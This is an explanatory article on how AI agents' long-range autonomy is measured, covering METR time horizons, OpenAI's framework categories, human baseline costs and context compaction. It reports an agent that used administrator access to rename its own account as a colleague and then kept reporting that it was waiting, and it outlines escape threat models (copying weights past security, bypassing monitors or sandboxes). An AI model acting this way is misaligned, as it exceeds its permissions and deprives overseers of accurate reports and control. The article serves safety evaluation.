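# Measuring long-range autonomy in AI agents

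## What long-range autonomy is and why it is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Software carries out the action and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses again, until it stops or something stops it. Long-range autonomy is an agent's ability to pursue a goal of many steps for hours, days or weeks without a person steering it. Some AI developers have written safety rules that depend on how much of this ability a model has. Few tests are long enough to measure it directly, so developers and outside evaluators rely on shorter ones, and much of the subject concerns how well results on short tests predict performance on long tasks.

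### An agent at work

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows the parts of an agent fairly well, partly because it went wrong. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find a code repository (the files that make up a software project), then copy the repository and start a server.

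At each turn, the model receives a text containing its instructions, its earlier actions and their results, and it writes the next action. Models process text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and on a long job the record of past actions can outgrow it. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text for each turn, passes the model's actions to the tools and decides when the run ends. If the record grows too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Wang and colleagues define an agent as a model plus its harness, so a test score applies to the combination, and the same model in a different harness is measured as a different agent.

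In the software company, the agent had logged in to the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions. The agent had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

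### Four meanings of "long"

By its count of actions, that was a long run. Yet only two of the 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, the new account name and the misdirected message, and most of the rest was waiting. Researchers use "long" for at least four quantities, and a run can be long in one of them and short in another:

- human time, the working time a skilled person would need for the task;
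- steps or tokens, the amount of acting, reading and writing the agent does;
- clock time, from the start of the run to its end;
- time without human input, the stretch between one human intervention and the next.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a paper on long tasks for agents, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an agent completes at a fixed rate of reliability, such as half the time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, was nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that such a figure measures how hard the task is, and that the model itself may run for much less time than that, or for more. People often misread it as the time the model can keep working.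 Human time is useful as a measure because it stays the same when models get faster or harnesses change. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish a task that takes a person five hours because it involves many interdependent decisions from one that takes five hours only because a person needs that long to read a thousand files.

Step counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because an agent that keeps failing takes more steps. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes an agent that spends 50 actions on a simple task because it repeatedly fails at one part. To avoid this problem, the paper defines a task's length independently of any agent. Its "intrinsic horizon", *H\**, is the minimum number of effective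 actions an optimal policy would need to complete the task, which evaluators can establish from expert demonstrations, a solver program or a formal specification. This works well for puzzles and for tasks that researchers build step by step, but it is much less clear what *H\** would be for an open research question, where nobody knows the fewest actions needed.

A task's length in tokens is also different from the size of the model's context window. *The Horizon Gap* treats long context as a property of the model and the system that serves it, and a long horizon as a property of the task. An agent with a small window can complete a very long task if its harness summarises or discards records between steps, though this risks errors. A model with a very large window may only ever be used for tasks of a few steps.

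Clock time depends on more than the agent's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a paper on automated research, lists three other factors, which are the speed at which the model answers, the running time of the program that scores its attempts, and the overhead of the surrounding system. Several agents working in parallel can also do far more computation in an hour than one agent can. The paper therefore counts cumulative tokens, all the text that the models read and write over a run, which gives a reproducible scale as long as the models and their settings stay the same.

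The same paper gives evidence that token counts can mislead too. Agents use up tokens by rereading their growing history. In CORAL, an earlier system for long runs, a restarted agent resumes the conversation in which it decided to stop, and the extra computation largely repeats that decision. On a well-known geometry problem, packing 26 circles, two methods came within a thousandth of the best observed score after 0.67 million tokens, so a run of 20 million tokens on that problem would provide very little evidence about long-range ability.

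Two existing tests show how far these quantities diverge. Wang and colleagues contrast Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. Runs of Vending-Bench exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple. RE-Bench allows at most eight hours, but the work is hard. Which test is "longer" depends on the unit used to measure length.

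Many people take an agent's autonomy to mean how long it works without human input. Anthropic has measured this in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, by timing each turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic calls the measure an imperfect proxy. Turns get longer when users set more ambitious tasks, but a more capable model can finish the same job sooner, so turn length could fall even as ability rises.

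An agent can run for many days without working alone for that long. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result about reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward). The harness reset the agent's context 47 times, and each time the agent resumed the work from files. A person checked in once a day and received 25 questions or decisions from the agent. The run therefore lasted ten days, but the agent worked for only about a day at a time without a chance of human correction. The paper describes this single run as an existence proof, not a benchmark.

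Nijkamp and colleagues argue that the size of a run matters less than what it outlasts: the context window, the process running the agent, the interval between human check-ins, and the time until a component the agent relies on fails. Wang and colleagues reach a compatible view by studying failures. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on the agent keeping track of its state, respecting dependencies between steps or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions. Both definitions seem closer to what a safety evaluator wants to know than any single count, but they are harder to turn into a number, which is probably why people still use counts.

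### Ability and permission

Nijkamp and colleagues define autonomy as the share of decisions an agent takes without a person. This definition describes a deployed system reasonably well, but it mixes the model's ability with the user's settings. A user can raise the share by changing a setting, without making the model any more capable.

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action the agent takes. Usage data show that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched every approval to automatic in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

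Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The best evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, as one would expect if trust and habit were part of the cause. But product improvements could produce the same smooth curve, and the number of users was also growing quickly. The contrast with METR's five-hour figure is weaker evidence because that figure measures human time, while turn length measures clock time. Anthropic acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. The data also come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work. The overhang is likely real, but its size can't be determined from these figures.

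Limits on an agent's ability and limits on its permissions differ in how they affect safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, lists them as separate arguments a developer could make for why a misaligned model would not cause harm. One argument is that the model lacks the ability to carry out tasks autonomously, and another is that the system denies it the permissions or channels it would need. The second limit can disappear when an administrator changes a configuration or the agent finds a way around the restriction. Measurements of long-range autonomy concern the first. Usage data can show that an agent has worked alone for 45 minutes, but not that it would have failed at five hours.

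### The term in OpenAI's framework

The phrase "long-range autonomy" owes much of its currency to OpenAI, which arrived at it by splitting up a broader idea. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), "Model autonomy" was one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It had four levels:

| Level | What the model can do |
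|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | Reliably chain varied actions and acquire resources, such as renting a cloud server, or complete well-specified coding tasks in a small or toy repository |
| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction, or copy itself out past existing security, or do AI research fully autonomously |

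A model that still scored above "medium" with safeguards in place could not be deployed. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative. One difficulty is that the scale begins with the number of actions a model can chain together and ends with three quite different feats. A model might be able to do AI research unaided but not earn enough money to keep itself running. No level includes a length of time.

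Version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, split the category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with its own thresholds. "Long-range Autonomy" and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" (surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown) became Research Categories. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI defines Research Categories as capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, and that it is working on now to prepare for future risks. OpenAI said it placed long-range autonomy there because its threat models, or accounts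 of how the harm would come about, were not yet mature enough. In the post announcing the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the Tracked Categories as the areas where it had mature evaluations and said it was still developing advanced ones for the Research Categories.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy more narrowly than the everyday sense, as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause one of the "High" threats in its Preparedness Framework, such as a cyberattack. This includes deceiving people where the plan requires it. The definition sets no length in hours, steps or tokens, so an evaluator who wants a number has to work it out from the particular threat. Long-range autonomy is a Research Category and has no High or Critical level of its own, although OpenAI attaches a safeguards requirement to it.

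Later documents have not filled the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the top tier outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can "operate autonomously for extended, sustained periods of time". OpenAI does not give a number for "extended", and it calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. In its August 18, 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect more capable models.

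### Why the quantity matters for safety

The more an agent can do between human checks, the more decisions each check has to cover. Suppose each step has an independent probability *p* of an uncaught mistake. The chance that *n* steps contain no such mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 90% for ten steps and about 37% for a hundred. Real runs are more complicated because mistakes cluster and agents sometimes notice and fix them, so it is important to know how often agents do this.

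Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which agents recovered, so it cannot show how often they do, and a language model did the annotation. Still, most of the runs lasted only dozens of steps or fewer, and even in runs this short, a reviewer who saw only the final output would have seen it well after the fault occurred. Nijkamp and colleagues add that in longer runs, compressing the record removes the evidence a later check would need.

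Longer periods between checks also give a model more opportunity to act on unwanted aims, whether these come from a malicious user or from training that went wrong. Most of the harms that worry developers require a series of actions. To escape its developer's control, a model would have to get past security, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another machine, and obtain the money and computers to keep running. A model that loses track of its task after twenty steps cannot do this, whatever its aims. OpenAI's 2023 framework called autonomy a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement and resource acquisition. A low measurement can therefore be used to argue that a model is safe, which makes an underestimate dangerous in a way that an overestimate is not.

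Long-range autonomy increases the risk from a model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI warns in the 2025 framework that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass monitoring or sandboxes (the sealed environments in which agents run) might compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. Working without human help is also part of the Critical threshold for cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. In *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed a model at that level for the first time and described it as able to do such work without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

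The other case is fully automated AI research and development, which is OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The early sign would be an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The later sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Such research consists of long projects, so an agent that needs a person's correction every hour can speed it up but cannot take it over. OpenAI is concerned that, with full automation, new capabilities and risks would emerge faster than it could identify and mitigate them with its current oversight.

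## Building long tasks with known human times

To measure a time horizon, an evaluator needs tasks with known human completion times. Timing a few skilled people is cheap for a ten-minute task, but so expensive for a task of several weeks that evaluators mostly estimate the time instead. METR's suite shows how people make tasks for this purpose and why long ones are scarce.

### From a piece of work to a test task

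METR takes most of its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These fields are relevant to the threats that worry developers, and a program can often check whether the work is correct. The choice also limits how far the results apply to other fields. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated with new measurements, reports that tests in other fields gave similar exponential trends but different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

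A long task also has to be a single task. METR looks for coherent units of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces, so evaluators can't make long tasks by joining short ones together. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for a few facts isn't a long task either, because many people could split up the search. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

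The next step is to write the instructions. Human testers generally get the same instructions, tools and access as the agent, because otherwise the human time and the agent's score would apply to different tasks. If a task depends on something a worker would normally learn from colleagues, or from months with the code, the instructions have to include it. This is hard to get right. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed the definitions of 40 of its 170 tasks and dropped another 15. The usual reasons were a confusing description, an error in the scoring, or an opening for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the intended work.

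The task also needs an environment and a scorer. The environment is a computer set up with the files, programs and data that the work requires, and the scorer is usually a program that checks the result. Both have to keep working for the full length of the task. A scorer that works for a one-line bug fix may be useless for a week-long project that two competent people would finish in different ways.

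METR then hires contractors to attempt the task and asks them to work as quickly as possible. It describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from universities ranked in the world's top 100. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner.

The last step is to combine the successful attempts into one time. METR uses the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people succeed in two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is about 4.7. The geometric mean gives equal weight to someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long, so one very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time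 someone took in a quality check of the task.

### METR's suite and its thin long end

The suite behind METR's original time horizon paper of March 2025 had 170 tasks from three sources. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a critical article on the suite, gives the breakdown:

| Source | Tasks | Time a person needs | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work |
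| HCAST | 97 | About 1 minute to 30 hours | Mostly software tasks, with some others such as looking up facts on Wikipedia |
| RE-Bench | 7 | A working day (8 hours) or more | AI research engineering |

Nearly two fifths of the tasks thus took a person 30 seconds or less. That was sensible when the suite had to cover models going back to 2019, most of which could do very little, but it left few tasks hard enough for strong models to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

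Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision, was partly a response to this. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the original paper but had since passed its quality checks. It also removed 15 tasks, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks, and the other 26 had estimated times. In the older suite, six of the 14 long tasks had measured times, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% as the number of long tasks grew. METR reported this itself, and said that even the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By May 2026, its results page carried a warning that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

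Adding tasks also changes what the suite measures. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. The change raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 by 57%. If a developer set a threshold in hours of time horizon, a model could cross it because the evaluator had changed the suite.

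### What baselines of a 100-hour task would cost

The obvious way to get human times for longer tasks is to pay people to do them. The cost depends on the wage, the length of the task and how often people fail, because the evaluator pays for failed attempts too.

Suppose a task takes *T* hours, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt lasts a fraction *f* of *T* before the person gives up. To get *k* successes, the evaluator should expect *k*(1 − *p*)/*p* failures on the way. At an hourly wage *w*, the expected cost is

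*w* × *k* × *T* × (1 + *f* × (1 − *p*)/*p*).

For an illustrative wage, take $150 an hour, the rate that METR assumed for skilled work in a separate study of AI research costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is within the range that METR's baseliners could earn. Witkin reports pay of $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. The success rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much they matter. For three successful baselines of a 100-hour task, the expected costs are:

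| Share of attempts that succeed | Failures stop halfway | Failures run the full 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 50% | $67,500 | $90,000 |
| 25% | $112,500 | $180,000 |

An eight-hour task with a 50% success rate would cost $7,200 if failed attempts ran the full eight hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the rising price of such tests, says many academics were shocked in 2024 by the hundred-thousand-dollar cost of GPQA, a whole benchmark of difficult science questions. Three baselines of a single 100-hour task could cost about as much, not including the cost of building the task.

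One such task would not be enough. Thirty, about as many as Time Horizon 1.1 had at eight hours or more, would cost $2.7 million if half the attempts succeeded and the failed ones ran to full length. That is a lot for a research nonprofit, though not for a large AI developer. Finding the people may be harder than finding the money. The thirty tasks would take 18,000 hours of skilled work, or about nine person-years, and each baseliner would have to work full-time for two and a half weeks on a task whose output nobody needs. An evaluator could save a third of the money by settling for two baselines per task, but then each human time would depend on just two people.

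The expense of human baselines makes tasks easier as well as shorter. More baseliners fail when a single mistake ruins a task, and in the table the full-length cost doubles when the success rate falls from 50% to 25%. METR has acknowledged that its tasks are forgiving partly for this reason.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on November 20, 2026, and evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two kinds of new tasks. METR estimates that some would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Others are more open-ended, including one in which a model designs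 a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers judge it.

The new longer tasks extend the range in which a strong model can still fail. The open-ended tasks add work that a scoring program can't check, which the earlier suites left out largely because of how they were built. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the update's move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

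In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written earlier in 2026, a METR staff member predicted that colleagues might struggle to create new software tasks of a similar kind that could measure the best agents through the end of the year. The essay says that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, though not perfectly. Either project would take a person working alone weeks or months. Such projects are appealing as test tasks because the specification already exists, but it is very hard to measure how long a person would take to complete one. The agents' results also suggested that well-specified projects may be easier for agents than the time a person needs would imply.

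METR's study of AI research costs shows how an evaluator can estimate human effort without running baselines. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their 82 recorded improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain in speed.

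The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain. The interviews also showed that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work. Someone who estimates a task's length from its finished solution doesn't see those ideas and would probably guess too low. Failed ideas may take only minutes on a short task but can take up most of a research project, so the error is likely to be worst on long tasks, where evaluators rely most on estimates. Comparing estimates with measured times would reveal such an error, but in Time Horizon 1.1 this was possible for only five long tasks.

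### Whose time, and which attempts

Even a measured time depends on who does the work. METR's baseliners start with little context, so METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need far less time. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports estimates of this gap as high as tenfold. If the gap were tenfold on every task, a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be a one-hour horizon based on the times of people who know the work.

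Context includes both familiarity with the codebase and knowledge of the techniques a task requires. *Review: Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a programmer's notes on METR's paper, gives the example of a task about speeding up code on graphics processors. Someone familiar with the codebase might be faster than the baseliners, and someone who knew nothing about graphics processors would be slower. An employee may have only the first kind of context, and a contractor only the second.

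The right people to time depend on the threat, so a single human time for each task isn't suitable for every threat. Contractors start with little context, as does an attacker who breaks into an unfamiliar network, so contractor time seems a fair measure of that work. But an agent that takes over an AI developer's research would replace people who know their own systems very well, and for that threat contractor time makes the agent look more capable than it is.

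Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If a fourth person joined the three who finished in two, four and eight hours but gave up after ten, METR's method would drop that person and leave the task's human time at four hours. The fourth person would have needed more than ten hours, if they could have finished at all. Counting them at exactly ten would raise the geometric mean to about five hours, which is still too low. The remaining times come from people who were good at the task, so the task looks shorter than it would be for a typical baseliner. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

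This bias probably grows with task length, because a longer task gives people more chances to fail or lose patience. An evaluator may also give the hardest tasks to the strongest baseliners to avoid paying for failures, which is reasonable but makes those tasks look even shorter. An error that increases with task length distorts the growth rate as well as the horizons, whereas an error of the same factor in all human times would change every horizon by that factor and leave the growth rate correct.

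METR's human times are too long because its baseliners have little context, but leaving out failed attempts makes them too short. There's no reason to expect these errors to cancel, because the first depends on how much local knowledge helps with a task and the second on how often people fail it. Publishing every attempt, including its outcome and the baseliner's experience, would let others calculate human times in the way that suits their question.

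### Witkin's criticism

Witkin thinks the problems with METR's benchmark are much too serious for a correction factor to fix. He argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI models will soon replace knowledge workers or pose severe risks. His three main objections concern the people who were timed, their pay and the tasks.

The HCAST team recruited 140 baseliners, primarily through the professional networks of METR's employees, and they made 563 attempts. METR's time horizon paper used 286 successful baselines for its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, often by the same people. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people, all from one social circle, to software engineers in general.

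The small sample is probably a lesser problem than the shared network. Three people can give a badly wrong time for one task, but if the errors are independent, many of them average out when an evaluator fits a curve through a hundred tasks. The shared network could bias the times in the same direction on every task, and adding tasks would not remove that bias. A random sample of the profession wouldn't give METR what it wants either, which is the time of a skilled engineer rather than an average one. METR lacks a second group of skilled people, recruited elsewhere, to show how much the choice of group matters.

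Witkin also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so that slow work earned more. However, METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. A baseliner who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners took on the task, and the fastest received an additional bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

Someone paid $80 an hour for a task that takes ten hours on average would earn $1,840 if they were the fastest and finished in eight hours ($640 in wages and $1,200 in bonuses). If they took twelve hours and someone else was faster, they would earn $1,360 ($960 in wages and $400 in bonuses). Anyone who might come first therefore has a strong financial reason to work quickly. Someone with no chance of coming first would earn $1,200 for ten hours and $1,360 for twelve, so for them Witkin's complaint is right, unless they have other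 paid work waiting. The scheme could therefore have inflated some human times, which would make models look better. It isn't clear by how much, but an evaluator could find out by paying a second group a fixed fee.

His other objection to HCAST is contamination, which happens when a test's answers are in a model's training text. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. To see how many of these were in the time horizon suite, Witkin checked its task families, which are groups of tasks with the same basic structure. Of the 35 families he could identify, out of 46, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but not public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the suite carried some risk of contamination. This figure is rough, because it counts families of unequal size as if they were tasks, and a public solution doesn't prove that a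 model memorised it. Still, contamination could distort comparisons between models, because a newer model may have been trained on more of the answers. Wrong human times would not have this effect, since they are the same for every model.

Witkin's conclusion goes further than his evidence supports. His evidence shows that the hours attached to METR's results are uncertain, possibly by a large factor, and a developer that sets a threshold in hours has to allow for that. The results are still informative even if the hours are wrong, because a model that completes tasks on which earlier models always failed has gained some ability, unless it memorised the answers or cheated.

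### Messier tasks

The objection that METR's tasks are unrealistic is the one that METR most readily accepts. Its time horizon paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes:

- A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements.
- No task involves other autonomous agents, whether as partners or as opponents.
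- Few tasks require the agent to economise on a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes some of what this leaves out. In a workplace, it can be unclear which task needs doing, and the goal may change as people work on it. Afterwards, they may disagree about whether the work was good.

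METR tried to measure the effect of such differences. Its researchers defined 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score every task that takes a person a minute or longer. Models did worse on the messier half of these tasks than on the less messy half, and none succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result, because the messier half is closer to what software engineers do.

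The 30% success rate comes from a paper published in March 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, so it is weak evidence about current models. It also depends on how long the tasks in the messier half of the suite are. If the messier tasks tended to be longer, some of the gap would come from length, and only a comparison of messy and tidy tasks of equal length would isolate the effect of mess. A success rate from a single year also can't show how fast models are improving on messy work. And the messier half of METR's suite is still fairly tidy, since a program scores those tasks too.

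That last point suggests that the gap between tests and real work is larger than the difference between the two halves shows. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

The missing features matter more for some safety risks than for others. An agent that tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers would face defenders who react, and one mistake might expose it, so success on static, forgiving tasks could easily overstate its chances. Writing an exploit for a known piece of software is much closer to the tasks in the suite, because the agent can test each attempt in private and start again when it fails.

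## Running the agent: context compaction, budgets and other harness choices

An evaluator who has timed tasks still has to choose the harness and limits for the agent's attempts. The harness controls what the model sees at each turn. This may hardly matter on a short task, but on a long one the record of the run outgrows the context window, and the model's later decisions depend on what the harness keeps in context.

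### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the context reaches a set size. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, the default is 90% of the context window (UK AISI, *Compaction*). In Anthropic's service for developers, the default is 150,000 tokens (Anthropic, *Compaction*). Some models accept a million tokens, but they use very long contexts less well. Agent systems often compact well before the window is full for this reason, according to *Slipstream* (2026).

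The harness keeps some text word for word. Inspect keeps the system message (the agent's standing instructions) and the original task. The harness in *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, also keeps the latest action and its result. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, in a setup where the summary replaced everything except the system message, so after a compaction the agent knew its task only as far as the summary restated it.

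The harness gets the summary by pausing the work and sending the model one more instruction. In RECAP, this instruction is to write a handover for another agent, covering progress and key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any data needed to continue. The model doing the task usually writes the summary, though a harness can give the job to a cheaper model. In OpenAI's service, the result is an encrypted item that OpenAI says isn't meant for people to interpret, so an evaluator can't read it to see what is missing.

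The run then resumes in a fresh context made up of the kept text and the summary. Any files the agent has written are still there. When the context fills again, the model summarises text that includes the previous summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each further compaction can only discard more information, and that the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need.

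Summaries tend to lose particular kinds of information:

- Exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases disappear first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026).
- The difference between a plan and a fact can disappear. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The agent later can't tell a plan that the model wrote into the summary from something the environment established.
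- The agent can lose its place in the task. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions of agents that had a summary with those of agents that had the full history. The difference was clearest when the work was already finished, because agents with a summary more often carried on.

Losses can build up over repeated compactions. Suppose a run produces 2 million new tokens, and compaction cuts the context from 160,000 tokens to 10,000 each time it fills. The first compaction comes after 160,000 tokens and the others follow every 150,000, for a total of 13. If a detail survives each summary with probability 0.95, it survives all 13 with probability 0.95^13, or about 0.51. If the context filled at 900,000 tokens instead, the run would need only two compactions, and the detail would survive both with probability of about 0.90.

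### Notes, fresh sessions and sub-agents

When the context is full, the crudest alternative to compaction is truncation. The harness deletes the oldest messages or clears the results of old actions, without using a model to decide what matters.

An agent can also keep notes in files. Inspect combines this with compaction. As the context approaches the compaction trigger, it warns the model to save key decisions, file paths and next steps. The agent can reread its notes word for word after any number of compactions, but they help only if it recorded the right information and consults them later.

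To start a fresh session, the harness ends the conversation and opens a new one, in which the agent first reads a handover note. This resembles a compaction that keeps nothing verbatim, but the harness can do it at a convenient moment, and people can inspect and correct the note. In the ten-day run that Nijkamp and colleagues describe, the agent began each new session by reading a checkpoint file, then the person's standing decisions, the plan and the open questions. The harness did not let the agent end a session before writing its checkpoint.

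Delegating work to sub-agents slows the growth of the main agent's context. The main agent writes a brief, and a sub-agent with its own context does the work and returns a short result. In the ten-day run, the main agent read at most forty lines of any log or source file and delegated the rest across 438 worker sessions. Either agent may miss something the other left out of the brief or the result. Salle and colleagues suggest, as future work, comparing delegation with the best compaction method in the same harness.

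### What compaction does to scores

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured the effect of a single compaction. It used 200 tasks in web search, coding and office work that a fixed agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed. On average, it completed 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5, it completed 68.5%.

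The effect of compaction timing depended heavily on where the agent's progress was stored. In web search, the evidence an agent has gathered is mostly in its context, and success fell from 52.9% after an early compaction to 34.6% after a late one. In coding, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, since by the late stage much of the work was in the code. An agent that started from the late stage with the code but no history still succeeded 71.9% of the time.

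These figures probably overstate how much compaction hurts performance in ordinary use. The coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, so a summary at a tenth of the length had a few hundred tokens at most, whereas a harness that compacts at 150,000 tokens has room for a summary of several thousand. The limit on actions was also tight enough that an agent could fail by repeating a few steps.

Salle and colleagues studied runs long enough to need compaction. They used the OpenCode harness throughout and varied the token count at which compaction starts from 160,000 to 380,000. They tested this on three benchmarks, in which agents replicate research papers, rebuild programs and train small models. The setting made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 compacted many times per run at the lowest setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window,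 did worse with early compaction, scoring 0.38 on paper replication at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

They also tried four alternatives to a plain summary by the same model, and none did better. Saving a full copy of the old context to disk, which in principle loses nothing, lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on paper replication from 0.38 to about 0.24. Summaries by a smaller model made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43, so an evaluator can't assume that a compaction method that works for one model will work for another. The study covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs per task and setting, so it could easily have missed small effects, but it would probably have detected a loss as large as the one Chen and colleagues found.

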